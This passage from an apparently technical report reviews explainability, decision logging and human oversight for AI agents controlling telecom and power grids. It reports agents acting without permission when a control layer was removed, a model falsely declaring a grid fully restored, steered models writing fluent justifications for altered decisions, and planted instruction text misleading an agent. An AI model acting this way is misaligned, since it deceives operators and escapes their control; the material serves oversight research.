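| Agent that switches load on a power grid | probably high-risk if it is meant to prevent dangerous overloads | no example covers it; its stated purpose may be efficiency |

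The Commission lists network optimisation among the uses that are not high-risk. This probably covers Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which adjusts the network to cope with crowds. However, the Commission treats a traffic control system as high-risk, even though it describes better traffic flow as a key advantage, because a malfunction could cause accidents or obstruct ambulances. A mobile network that fails to connect a call for an ambulance can do comparable harm. Traffic lights also keep cars from colliding, a direct physical role that a phone network lacks, but this difference does not explain why obstructing an ambulance should count towards high-risk status when failing to connect a call for one does not.

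A trouble-ticket agent that only sorts fault reports and sends them to engineers is clearly outside the category. If the agent also diagnoses the fault and changes the network to fix it, the company has to assess all of these steps together and can't assume that the agent is still outside the category.

The Commission excludes forecasts of power grid imbalances, even when an error could affect the grid's stability, because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm. This reasoning is weaker if an agent switches equipment based on the forecast without human review.

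Anomaly detectors are the hardest systems to classify. One tool that the Commission lists as high-risk finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution and grid stability. Of the tools it lists as not high-risk, one finds anomalies in grid data for the human operator to check, and another warns the control room of impending outages. All three tell an operator that something may be wrong with the grid, so a supplier could describe a single product in any of these ways.

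The Commission's reasons for excluding the outage-warning tool leave its classification in doubt. The Commission argues that a false warning creates no outage, but it does not discuss a missed warning. Yet in its example of a system that recognises heavy vehicles and other loads on weak bridges, the system is high-risk because it could miss a detection. The Commission also argues that the warning tool merely gives the operator more options, which is hard to reconcile with its view that human involvement does not affect classification. A better argument is that the tool is only one of several precautions. In that case, a company would have to know what else protects its grid before it could classify the tool.

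For an agent that switches load, the purpose matters most. An agent meant to relieve overloads before they damage equipment limits physical harm by adjusting the infrastructure, which is one of the functions on the Commission's list. In the outage-warning example, the operator switches the load after receiving the warning, and the Commission stresses that the tool does not act by itself. A supplier could not make that argument for an agent that does the switching. If the agent moves load only to reduce costs, the supplier will probably call it an optimiser, but it might still qualify because a wrong switch could black out a region, unless independent protection would contain the error.

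The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. Until it does, a network company would be prudent to treat both the anomaly detector and the load-switching agent as high-risk. Their mistakes can have wide effects and may be hard to undo, so the company would want explanations of their outputs whatever their legal classification.

### Voluntary guidance and industry positions

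Three documents outside EU law deal directly with AI in critical networks. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) intends to write. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, covers language models and similar systems in *Potential requirements and methodology for deploying and assessing generative AI models* (2025). The equipment maker Ericsson gives its view in *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026).

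| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 and 26 | binding; applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | logs, output that people can interpret, oversight by competent people |
| European Commission's classification guidelines | draft; not binding even when final | no explanations; they interpret which systems are high-risk |
| Sheh and Stanley for NIST | concept note for voluntary guidance | explainability as one of several stringent requirements |
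| ITU report | informative, with no mandatory provisions | research on explainability, as an option |
| Ericsson white paper | a company's own position | explanations for models and whole systems, with conventional software to constrain agents |

NIST's concept note of 7 April 2026 takes the strongest position on explainability. Sheh and Stanley list it among the sector's stringent requirements, along with deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing functions gradually as conditions worsen). They do not limit these requirements to components that protect equipment from physical damage, so the planned guidance could cover a telecom optimiser that the Commission would leave out.

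The note does not define explainability or say how to test it. One of its examples is a diagnostic assistant that gives "traceable, auditable rationales" for its recommendations. That assistant is deterministic, but a language model, as Ericsson points out, can produce different text from the same input. A network company could get closer to NIST's aim if the model only proposed and described the final decision and conventional software made or checked it. Sheh and Stanley also want the guidance to help infrastructure companies explain their requirements to developers and suppliers, so the guidance could be useful in contracts even though no law enforces it.

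The ITU report ranks explainability much lower. It labels a potential requirement "of critical value" if it is necessary to get the benefits of a use case, "expected" if it is important but not strictly necessary, and "of added value" if it is optional. The report considers it "of added value" for telecom companies to pursue research on interpretability and explainability, and "of critical value" that a model can call software tools and produce output in the expected format, such as JSON, a common data format.

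The ranking probably reflects the ITU's purpose. The report justifies explainability as a benefit to customer trust and regulatory compliance, and does not mention the operator who has to approve a change. It also appeared in March 2025, before Deutsche Telekom announced that RAN Guardian was live. The report is more demanding elsewhere, where it describes international standards for evaluating model transparency as critical and expects companies to avoid making their networks completely dependent on generative AI.

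The industry association TM Forum defines a voluntary scale of network autonomy, from level 0 to level 5. The scale measures automation rather than explainability.

Ericsson has a commercial interest in presenting AI as trustworthy, which makes its doubts about language models more telling. It writes that a model can be asked to explain its output step by step, but the explanation can be as unreliable as the model's other text. It suggests connecting the model to a structured description of telecom concepts and the actual network configuration, so that explanations use well-defined terms. This may prevent some factual errors, but it would not have exposed the false reason in the Christmas market example, where the load figure was correct and every term was clear.

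Ericsson distinguishes explanations of a single model from explanations of a whole system, which trace how each component contributes to the result, starting from the inputs. An operator supervising an agent needs a whole-system explanation, because the agent's decision may depend on several models and tools. However, most of Ericsson's worked examples are about conventional machine learning.

In one case described by Ericsson, a controller that has learned by trial and error saves energy by deciding when to activate antennas. Before it went live, engineers used feature attribution to check what it had learned. Afterwards they used another method to summarise its past behaviour in sentences, for instance that it activates an antenna when throughput on a particular layer of the network is low, so that they could compare this behaviour with what they had expected. Ericsson reports that the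 explanations gave the customer enough trust to move the controller from a simulator to the live network, but gives no figures on whether they led to better decisions. Under the Commission's draft, the controller would probably count as an optimiser, so the AI Act would not have required any of this work.

Ericsson recommends that a person approve an agent's dangerous operations. When an agent acts too fast for that, Ericsson recommends that conventional software check and constrain its actions. It specifies that this software must not use a language model, because text planted in the data the agent reads could then manipulate the software as well as the agent.

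## Recording what the agent saw, checked and did

The AI Act does not list what logs must contain for critical infrastructure, so a network company has to decide what to record. A decision record depends less on the model's own account than other explanations do, because conventional software can write nearly all of the record.

The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends logs that reveal tampering, numbered versions of the agent's rules, and a record of every change to its memory. The versions matter in the Christmas market example because someone could delete the old instruction the next morning. Investigators could then find the cause only if the record had kept the text the agent retrieved.

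### The fields of a record

In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) had a group of language-model agents decide which customers to reconnect first after a power cut on simulated local grids. At each step, the agents could reconnect a load, repair a line, start a local generator or close a tie switch, which is normally open and links two parts of the grid.

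The table shows a completed record for one of their decisions, to reconnect the load at bus 5. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The right-hand column has invented examples of what a real control room would add.

| Field | Published example | Invented additions for a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Intent as given | restore as much load as possible, weighted by priority, with critical loads first | "Get the clinic back first", typed at 02:14 |
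| Intent as interpreted | prefer reconnecting loads and starting generators; avoid repairs and tie switches; focus on buses 5 and 18 | the clinic is at bus 5; no repair crew before 03:00 |
| Data read | state of the simulated grid, including failed lines and reachable buses | time of each reading; no reading from bus 8 |
| Sources retrieved | summary of the agents' recent actions | switching procedure, version 7, full text |
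| Tool calls and results | power-flow calculation after each step of each plan | program version, inputs and complete results |
| Rejected options | other plans, which restored less weighted load or no critical load | every plan with its figures |
| Checks passed | no voltage or line loading outside the limits | the limits in force that night |
| Approver | none | name, time and a copy of the screen |
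| Outcome | not reported for this action | bus 5 live at 02:19, voltage normal |

The record needs the intent in both forms because people can spot a misreading only by comparing them. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a control-room assistant on a model of the Greek transmission grid. In 3 of 60 runs that needed approval, the language model proposed an action on one power line when the request had named two. The proposals were valid, so the software held them for approval as usual. An approver who saw only the proposal would have had no sign that a line was missing.

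The record also needs figures for the rejected options. In the published example, the reason given for rejecting the other plans is that they restored less weighted load "or" no critical load. An operator cannot tell from this which plan failed on which point, or by how much.

### Taking numbers only from trusted programs

Rojas and colleagues' rule that every number must come from a trusted tool works only if software enforces it. In the Greek system, the model can only request one of nine approved tools or give a final answer. The software checks each request, runs the tool and condenses the result into labelled facts. F1, for example, might be the highest demand of the day, with its unit, its time and the tool that produced it. The model has to write "F1" where the number belongs, and the software inserts the value. If the model types a number itself, the software withholds the answer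 and sends a standard summary instead.

Mylonas and colleagues ran this system 590 times with their main model, and every number in the delivered answers came from a tool or from the request. The software withheld only 4 of 331 answers. The rule also held with three other models. When the researchers removed the whole control layer, only 39% of answers had support for all their numbers, and the model made up values in all 30 runs where data were missing. That comparison removed several protections at once. When they removed only the summaries and the final check, 93% of answers on a set of numerical tasks were still fully supported.

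The model can report a genuine number that doesn't answer the question. In 11 runs, it chose the wrong data or the wrong settings. For example, it once retrieved the generation forecast when asked for the next day's demand forecast. Each answer includes its source and time, so an operator could notice the mistake, but the researchers have not yet tested whether operators do.

Numbers are also easier to get right than claims about them. In *TelcoAgent*, Kim, Ron and colleagues (2026) built a system that forecasts seven performance measures for each mobile cell and explains the problems it expects. It draws its explanations from 13 specifications by 3GPP, the mobile network standards body. Language models first extract statements about what affects what, merge different names for the same thing, and rework any link with a confidence score below 0.9. The system then alters one measure at a time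 to see which forecasts change. For example, if altering signal quality changes the data speed forecast, the system looks for a mechanism in the standards that connects the two.

Before the system releases a report, it compares 33 numbers in the text with the computed values. Across 200 cells, 99.8% matched. A second language model scored how correct each claim in the reports was under the 3GPP standards, and the average was only 0.615 out of 1. Kim and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", but it measures agreement with the standards, not with what drove the forecast.

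Using the links from the standards raised the reports' relevance score from 0.748 to 0.807. The correctness score fell from 0.643 to 0.615, a drop the researchers consider within normal variation. A standard can establish that a mechanism exists without showing that it was operating in a particular cell at a particular time, so the record should keep both the passage the agent retrieved and the measurements indicating that it applied.

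### Checking a proposal before it runs

Chowdhury and Li let the language models choose only among actions that conventional software has found to be possible. The software first lists those actions and ranks them with a formula:

S(a) = 0.40 · O(a) + 0.25 · U(a) + 0.35 · C(a)

O is the load that action *a* restores immediately, weighted by priority. U is the extra load that can be restored as a result of the action, and C is 1 if the action restores a critical load and 0 otherwise. One model combines the best-ranked actions into four to six plans, each three to six steps long. The software tries every plan on a copy of the grid and recalculates the power flow after each step. A plan fails if any voltage falls outside 0.95 to 1.05 times its normal value or any line carries more than its rated load.

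Another model then picks a plan. The software carries out only the first action, recalculates, and starts again from the new state of the grid. If the action breaks a limit, the software cancels it.

The record should include the ranking scores, because the formula partly determines the decision. On the smallest grid, the system restored about 0.28 units of weighted load per action, which adds roughly 0.11 to a score. A critical load gets a further 0.35, so critical loads are probably at the top of the list before any language model receives it. Without the scores, a reader could attribute to the model a preference that the engineers built into the formula.

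That design has no human approval step. The Greek system adds one for actions that do more than answer a question. Each approval is valid once, for one user and one exact action, and expires after five minutes by default, so nobody can reuse it for an altered proposal. With the control layer removed, the model carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that required approval. The layer took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. The actions tested were simulations and forecasts, not switching operations on a live grid, and a test program played the operator and approved every valid proposal.

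Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks*, tested a similar check on a simulated mobile network with two cells. Cell A became crowded, and a small neural network (not a language model) recommended moving some of its users to cell B. Just before the move, the researchers cut cell B's capacity to 60%, a situation the neural network had not seen in training. Applying the recommendation directly relieved cell A but destabilised cell B. In the other version, a separate simulation used current readings to predict the effect on cell B, and the system blocked moves predicted to push cell B above 85% of its radio capacity.

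The explanation for a blocked proposal is unusually good because the record can include the limit, the predicted value and the readings behind the prediction, and an engineer can repeat the calculation. The engineer would still have to judge how good the simulation was. Here the network itself followed fixed formulas, which makes it easier to predict than a real one.

### How well the restoration agents performed

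Chowdhury and Li tested their system on grids with 33, 69 and 118 buses, with 25 outage scenarios for each. They compared it with a single language model that did all the jobs in one call, and with tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation and uses no language model. The table gives the weighted load that each method restored.

| Buses | Actions allowed | Group of agents | Single model | Tree search |
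|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 2.82 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| 33 | 15 | 4.10 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| 69 | 10 | 3.20 | 2.38 | 3.01 |
| 69 | 15 | 4.28 | 3.51 | 4.01 |
| 118 | 10 | 3.23 | 2.26 | 2.47 |
| 118 | 15 | 4.63 | 3.32 | 4.47 |

Two controllers trained by trial and error on 200 other scenarios did worse than both the agents and tree search. The agents beat tree search by 31% in one case but by only 3% to 7% in the other five. The results don't include any measure of variation between scenarios, so the small leads could be due to chance. The agents also restored at least as much critical load as tree search in every case.

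Tree search could also produce a good record, since it too simulates and scores its options. The case for using language models here therefore depends partly on their explanations, which the paper illustrates with one example but does not test. The agents were also slow, taking 26 minutes per scenario on average. On the largest grid, they took over three minutes per action when they had 15 actions.

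A second system is meant for use after a disaster, when the sensors that let operators see the grid have failed. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (Arka, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) covers phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current with precise GPS timing. A bus counts as visible if it or a direct neighbour has a working unit. Repair crews can fix only a few units at a time, so the order of repairs matters.

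The language model does not choose that order itself. It calls a program that divides the repair budget between zones of the grid according to a priority score:

I = αW + β(1 − O), with α + β = 1

W is the zone's importance, which is higher if it contains a hospital, for example, and O is the share of its buses that are visible. An optimisation program then chooses which units to repair in each zone. It plans three steps ahead but commits only to the first. The model explains the plan, and the operator can approve or change it before the system updates its state.

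The baseline ran the same programs without a language model. Both versions needed the same number of steps on a 30-bus grid, and also on a 57-bus grid with 70% of the units out of action. With 90% out, the version with the language model needed 7.8% more steps on average and failed to finish in about 22% of runs. Some of these runs failed because the repair budget was too small, others because the model stopped early or reached its output limit. The model added explanations and answers to operators' questions but made the system somewhat less reliable.

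The model did much worse without the tools. Given a single prompt, it declared all the failed units repaired at once and reported that the whole grid was visible again. A record written by the model could therefore describe a recovery that never happened.

### Comparing the model's reasons with a person's

Arka and colleagues also checked eight of the model's explanations. A person wrote a reference explanation for each one, using the same budgets, scores and visibility figures the model had received. All eight passed the check, which required an explanation to name the same priority zone as the reference or follow the same logic for dividing the budget, and to contain no unsupported numbers.

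The researchers call this a faithfulness check, but it measures agreement with a person who read the same figures. It is also lenient, and in one round it counted two different reasons as consistent. The person wrote that zone 0 had the lowest priority score, so the other three zones got the budget. The model wrote that the repairs would help the least visible zones. These reasons differ because the priority score also depends on a zone's importance.

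Agreement is still more informative here than it would be for most agents, because the cause of the repair plan is largely known. A formula divided the budget and an optimisation program chose the units, so an explanation that correctly quotes their inputs and describes the formula gives much of the real cause. The test did not cover what the language model decided by itself, such as when to stop.

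It also did not cover the answers to operators' questions. In one exchange, the model gave zone 0's "score of 0.3143" as one reason for the zone's high priority. That number is probably the visible share of the zone's buses, since it rose as units came back. A larger share should lower the priority. Printing each variable's name beside its number, as the Greek system does, would make such a mix-up easier to spot.

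### Why the model preferred one permitted option

In the load-restoration system, the model that picks the plan returns only the plan's number and a confidence level. A separate model writes the reasons, using the plans, their scores and a summary of recent actions. It gets no information about why the first model made its choice. In the published procedure, it writes the reasons after the system has carried out the action, so an operator could not use them to decide whether to approve the action.

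Chowdhury and Li argue that the explanation is more than an after-the-fact story because it uses the same evaluations as the decision. That helps keep the facts right, but it does not establish which facts mattered. Suppose two plans both reconnect the clinic and pass every check. Plan A also reconnects 40 homes, while plan B reconnects 45 but relies on an old generator. The deciding model picks plan A, and the explaining model might write that this avoids the risk of the generator failing. The record would be the same whether the deciding model picked plan A for that reason or because it came first in the list.

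Someone would have to swap the order of the plans and run the model again to find out whether the order affected its choice, which is one way to test faithfulness. A reasoning trace would add the deciding model's own account to the record, but that account would need testing too.

A company can avoid the problem for some decisions by letting a formula choose among the permitted options. The load-restoration system already has such a formula for when a model returns an unusable answer. It adds points for weighted load and for the number of critical loads restored, and subtracts points for voltage and line violations. If the formula made every choice, the scores and weights would be the complete reason for it, and a language model would only have to propose plans and describe the result. How well this would work is unknown, because every answer in the 118-bus tests had the right format and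 the software never used the formula.

### Keeping the answers of several models

Asking several models and keeping all their answers also reveals more about a choice. *An Agentic AI Control Plane for 6G Network Slice Orchestration* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for network slices, which are virtual networks with guaranteed performance that share the same equipment. A customer might ask for a slice in Stockholm for two hours of autonomous vehicle tests, with delays under 10 milliseconds and a cost of at most €120. Three models separately draft the file that sets up the slice. The system stores all three drafts, and a fourth model checks them against the rules, then selects or combines them.

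Disagreement between drafts can help an operator by showing which choices the request left open. If two drafts reserve two processors for the slice and the third reserves eight, the operator knows to ask how much traffic the tests will create. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models that learned from similar examples can make the same mistake. In one example in the paper, the request is for three core network functions, but the printed file sets up only one, perhaps because the researchers shortened it. If all three drafts had left out the same two functions, comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

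Bandara and colleagues built their system on a test network with real radio equipment. They evaluated how well the models learned to write such files and translate requests, but not whether the stored disagreement helped anyone find an error. The record contains the drafts the fourth model rejected, but here too, the model's stated reasons for its choice may not be the real ones.

### Letting a decision lapse when its assumptions fail

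A record can also be useful while a decision is still in force. To monitor the assumptions behind a decision, Belter and Głąbowski would store it as *d* = (*a*, *α*, *δ*). Here *a* is the action, *α* the assumptions it needs, and *δ* the resources and other controllers it depends on. The decision is valid at time *t* only if

State(*t*) ⊨ *α* and Dependencies(*t*) ≈ *δ*

In words, the current state of the network must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must be roughly as they were.

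Suppose an energy-saving controller plans to switch off one of a cell's carriers (the frequency bands it transmits on). It assumes that traffic will stay low, the remaining capacity is enough, and no other controller needs the carrier. If a second controller forecasts a surge before the carrier is off, the software could reduce the carrier's power instead. If the carrier is already off, the software can switch it back on, provided the record contains the previous settings and a way to restore them.

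A language model may not reveal its assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski would take some from the company's own rules and infer others from the results of similar past decisions. The software also stores a snapshot of the network at the time of the decision. It can then check whether the assumptions still hold, without needing to know how the model reasoned.

Under the proposal, a decision with an incomplete list of assumptions is valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Traffic on a live network changes all the time, so a strict version of this rule would cancel decisions almost immediately. Engineers would have to set a tolerance for each condition, and loose tolerances could let an outdated decision stand. Software also cannot monitor an assumption that nobody listed, such as the absence of a construction crew next to a cable. The Greek system's five-minute limit on approvals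 is cruder, but it also covers some changes that nobody thought to list.

### Volume, confidentiality and missing entries

The load-restoration agents used about 95,000 tokens per scenario, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text. A company can store that cheaply, but nobody can read it during an outage. Mylonas and colleagues keep the raw result of every tool call for investigators and give the operator a short list of values with their sources. The language model also works from summaries. On the numerical tasks, it broke the rule against typing its own numbers in 2 of 132 draft answers with summaries and in 60 of 132 without them. The raw results are still necessary because a summary can leave out a reading that later matters.

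A complete record of a grid decision is also sensitive. It can reveal which lines are close to overload, which customers are critical, and which failures the grid could not withstand. Chowdhury and Li sent their data to OpenAI's models over the internet, which was harmless because they used standard test grids. A network company that did the same during an outage would give an outside firm a description of its weak points. The Greek team ran its models on its own hardware. It published the software but releases its processed measurements and test results only on request, under an agreement. None of these studies tests who should see which parts of a record. A company could give regulators or suppliers a version of the record with some entries removed, as long as it marks each removal.

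Unmarked gaps in the data are dangerous because a reader may assume that nothing is wrong. The Greek system records a missing measurement as missing, not as zero. If a calculation fails, the software reports that the result is unavailable, not that it found no violations. If fewer than half of the expected readings exist for a period, it gives the operator a warning instead of an answer.

The record can also expose an answer that is right by luck. In 3 of 50 runs with missing data, the language model correctly replied that the data were unavailable without calling the tool that would have shown this. An operator would have seen nothing wrong with the replies, but the logs contained no tool call, so the researchers counted the runs as failures.

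A network company can apply the same test before an action and refuse to execute any change whose record lacks a required entry. It then has to decide in advance what happens if the logging system fails during an emergency. When the Rogers outage began, engineers could not at first read their error logs, so a company should keep its decision records somewhere that does not depend on the network the agent is changing.

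## Making the model reason before it decides

In Chowdhury and Li's load-restoration system, a language model wrote its reasons only after the software had reconnected the load, so the reasons could not have affected that choice. Other researchers train or prompt a model to write its reasoning trace before its decision. Reasons written first may shape the decision, but the order does not guarantee this.

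### What the order can guarantee

If a language model writes "move users to cell B" and then "because cell A is overloaded", the second phrase can't have influenced the first. If it writes about the overload first, those words become part of the input it uses to produce the decision.

Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *CRAFT*, call such reasoning "pre-hoc", in contrast to methods such as SHAP, which fit an explanation to a finished decision. If *x* is the data, *t* the trace and *y* the decision, a model that reasons first works in this order:

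p(*t*, *y* | *x*) = p(*t* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *t*)

In words, the probability of a particular trace and decision is the probability of the trace given the data, times the probability of the decision given both the data and the trace. A model that decides first and explains later works in the opposite order:

p(*t*, *y* | *x*) = p(*y* | *x*) · p(*t* | *x*, *y*)

Any joint probability can be split either way, so the formulas only describe which part the model writes first. The last term of the first formula still includes *x*, so the model can decide directly from the data and ignore its own trace, in which case p(*y* | *x*, *t*) = p(*y* | *x*). In the Christmas market example, the agent could write a careful paragraph about the load on cell A and still move users because of the old instruction, which is part of *x*.

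A model may also lean towards a decision before it writes the first word of the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two open models with 4 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained simple classifiers on each model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. From the activations just before the trace began, the classifiers predicted whether the model would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

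The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision. Depending on the model and the test, the strongest push changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, and the model often wrote a fluent justification for the new one. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model correctly declined, while the altered one gave reasons for using the tool and set the volume to 100. A network agent might write an equally fluent justification for skipping a power-flow study.

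Other models seem to decide later. In *Why2Speak* (2026), one model's decision became readable only at the end of its trace. A previous study had found early decisions in larger models, but *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce the result in a model with 7 billion parameters. A network company would therefore have to test the particular model it uses.

### How CRAFT produces its training examples

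Gajjar and Shah wanted models that reason before they decide and are small enough to run inside a mobile network. Ordinary training on correct answers did not achieve this. After that training, Qwen 3.5 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, labelled 77% of the test cases correctly when it could answer directly. When they told it to reason first, its accuracy fell to 0% because it repeated fragments of its instructions and never gave a valid label. The drop therefore does not show that reasoning worsened the model's judgement.

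Reinforcement learning did not fix the problem. In the method they tried, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same question, in this case four. Software scores each attempt for its format, for containing a trace, and for the correct label. It then compares each score with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely. But if no attempt contains a valid label, all four get the same score for accuracy, and the model learns nothing about choosing labels. Gajjar and Shah call this the cold-start barrier.

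CRAFT gets around the barrier by giving the small model examples to imitate. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, receives the network readings and the true label and writes a trace that justifies the label. Software discards traces that are too short or badly formatted. Gemma then checks each remaining trace by trying to name the label from the readings and the trace, using a different prompt that leaves the label out. CRAFT keeps the example only if Gemma names the correct label. The small model then trains on the remaining examples, each consisting of readings, a trace and a label.

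*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a similar recipe for arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. Its model first tried each question unaided and got the answer as a hint only if it failed. CRAFT reveals the label every time but adds the separate check.

### Results on two radio datasets

The first dataset, TRACTOR, has 1,575 windows, each summarising 17 performance readings over 16 seconds. The model has to sort the windows into four kinds of traffic, such as broadband or traffic that needs very short delays. The second has 389 windows with four readings each, and the model has to detect radio interference. Gajjar and Shah used 70% of each dataset for training and 15% for the final test. The table gives the share of correct labels when the models had to reason first.

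| Training | Qwen 2B, traffic | Nemotron 4B, traffic | Qwen 4B, traffic | Qwen 4B, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 32.9% | 1.7% |
| Labels only | 0% | 0% | 54.0% | 18.6% |
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 1.7% |
| Labels, then GRPO | 0% | 0% | 56.5% | 11.9% |
| CRAFT | 81.0% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 94.9% |

CRAFT-trained models achieved macro-F1 scores of up to 86.5% for traffic and 94.6% for interference. Macro-F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Every CRAFT-trained model gave a valid label every time.

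Much of the improvement comes from giving a valid label more often. On the interference data, the model trained only on labels failed to give a valid label in 81% of cases and was correct in 18.6%, so it was right almost every time it gave a valid one. The same is true of both GRPO versions. On the traffic data, Qwen 4B usually gave a valid label after label-only training but still got many wrong, so CRAFT improved the decisions there too. However, CRAFT made five passes over its training examples, while label-only training made one. The GRPO runs were also limited to 12 hours on a single graphics card.

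Testing whether reasoning improves decisions requires comparing CRAFT with a model that answers directly. Gajjar and Shah report this comparison only for Qwen 2B, which scored 77% answering directly and 81% with CRAFT. Their percentages fit a traffic test set of 237 windows, so the difference is about ten windows and could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a four-point gap would take roughly 1,600 test windows per model, or fewer if both models labelled the same windows. The interference test set appears to have only 59 windows, of which CRAFT got 56 right, so its true accuracy on that task could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 98%.

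Further reinforcement learning after CRAFT did not help. Under three reward weightings, accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 82.7%, at most three windows below CRAFT alone. Gajjar and Shah acknowledge that they tested only two model families and only tasks with a fixed list of labels. An agent that writes network settings has no such list, and several answers may be correct, so the check would need a new design.

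### Does the trace cause the decision?

Gajjar and Shah call the traces they keep "causally informative" because the checker recovered the label from the readings and the trace. But the checker could also succeed with a useless trace. This can happen when the explanation gives the answer away or when the answer is obvious from the data alone, as Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

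Gemma had the label when it wrote each trace. If the trace ends with "so this is broadband traffic", the checker only has to copy the conclusion. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that small models readily do this. Garcia gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems and altered either the reasoning or the final answer. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 98.7% of the time when only the reasoning was wrong, but just 35.3% of the time when only the final answer was wrong.

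A model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in only 1% of cases, so Gemma, which is about as large, may also be harder to mislead. But the small models that CRAFT trains are in the size range where the stated answer mattered most. Such a model might write several sentences of analysis, name a label at the end, and then repeat it as the decision. The trace would then determine the decision, even though the analysis in it might have no influence.

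Easy data creates a different problem, because the checker can approve traces that contribute nothing. If it can label 80 of 100 windows correctly from the readings alone, it could approve 80 such traces. With only two possible labels, as in the interference data, even random guessing would get half the traces approved. Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor rationales for this reason. In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), training on every trace that reached the right answer also taught a model faulty logic. Training only on traces that a formal tool had certified avoided this and raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

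The remedy for easy data is to subtract what the checker can do without the trace, a measure that *REV* (2022) describes:

gain = share correct with data and trace − share correct with data alone

Hase and colleagues calculate a similar gain separately for explanations that give the answer away and those that do not, then average the two. They do not treat giving the answer away as a fault in itself, since people's explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Calculating the gain separately shows whether an explanation contributes anything beyond the answer.

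Gajjar and Shah do not report these comparisons. Five experiments would settle most of the question:

| Experiment | Result that would support CRAFT's claim |
|---|---|
| Give the checker the readings without the trace | it recovers far fewer labels |
| Delete the label and its synonyms from the trace | the checker still does better than with the readings alone |
| Ask Gemma to justify a false label | the checker still names the true label |
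| Train the small model on traces swapped between windows with the same label | it becomes less accurate |
| Change a key fact in the small model's own trace before it gives the label | the label changes to match |

The first three need no new training, only more runs of Gemma on fewer than 2,000 windows. Asking Gemma to justify false labels is probably the most revealing. If the checker accepts a good argument for any label, the filter selects persuasive traces, which an operator should not want.

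Swapping the traces also has a practical purpose, because higher accuracy after training on traces does not prove that the model uses what they contain. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes and gave some of them traces from other mazes. Those models performed about as well as models with the correct traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) got mixed results with deliberately wrong traces. One model answered 63.9% of questions correctly after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones, but on another dataset the correct traces worked better.

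Changing the small model's own trace matters most to an operator, because the operator reads the new traces that this model writes on the live network. CRAFT checks only the traces that Gemma writes for training.

### Reasoning in steps that an engineer can check

A trace is more useful if the operator can verify parts of it without trusting the model. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to diagnose slow 5G connections through a fixed series of checks. In their example, a test car gets 421 megabits per second where the network should deliver 600, and the model has to choose among seven possible causes.

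The trace starts with four checks, each of which rules out a possible cause. The car was not too fast (38 km/h, with a limit of 40), and it had enough radio capacity (177 resource blocks, with a minimum of 160). It had changed cells only once and was never more than 86 metres from the antenna. An engineer can confirm each result from the readings in seconds. The trace then gives the antenna's steep downward tilt as the cause.

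That last step is harder to verify. Three causes were left, and the trace includes no reason for rejecting the other two: interference from a neighbouring cell, and a neighbouring cell that offers higher speeds. The diagnosis is plausible, because an antenna 30 metres up that tilts down by 39 degrees points at the ground about 37 metres away, so the car could easily have been outside the main beam. But an engineer would want to see that calculation, and it isn't in the trace.

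The model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, found the right cause in 94.2% of cases on this dataset and 64.7% on a second one. When Zhou and colleagues trained it without the explanations but organised its input in the same way, it reached only 25.6% on the first dataset. The explanations seem to have helped a great deal, although some of the gain may again come from format. One comparison model scored 0.7%, far below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight causes, which suggests many of its answers were unusable.

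Zhou and colleagues used templates to generate the training explanations from the true label and the check results, so the final step may be a standard sentence that goes with the label. The four checks avoid this weakness because they compare readings with fixed limits. Conventional software could run them and put the results in the decision record, and the model would then explain only its choice among the remaining causes.

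### Prompting a large general model instead

A network company can also skip the training and ask a large general model to reason first. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes an agent that does this when a phone keeps switching back and forth between cells. The agent detects the repeated handovers, inspects the logs, examines how strongly the settings affect the problem, and recommends new values for them. It states the next step in each message, and a person approves the change.

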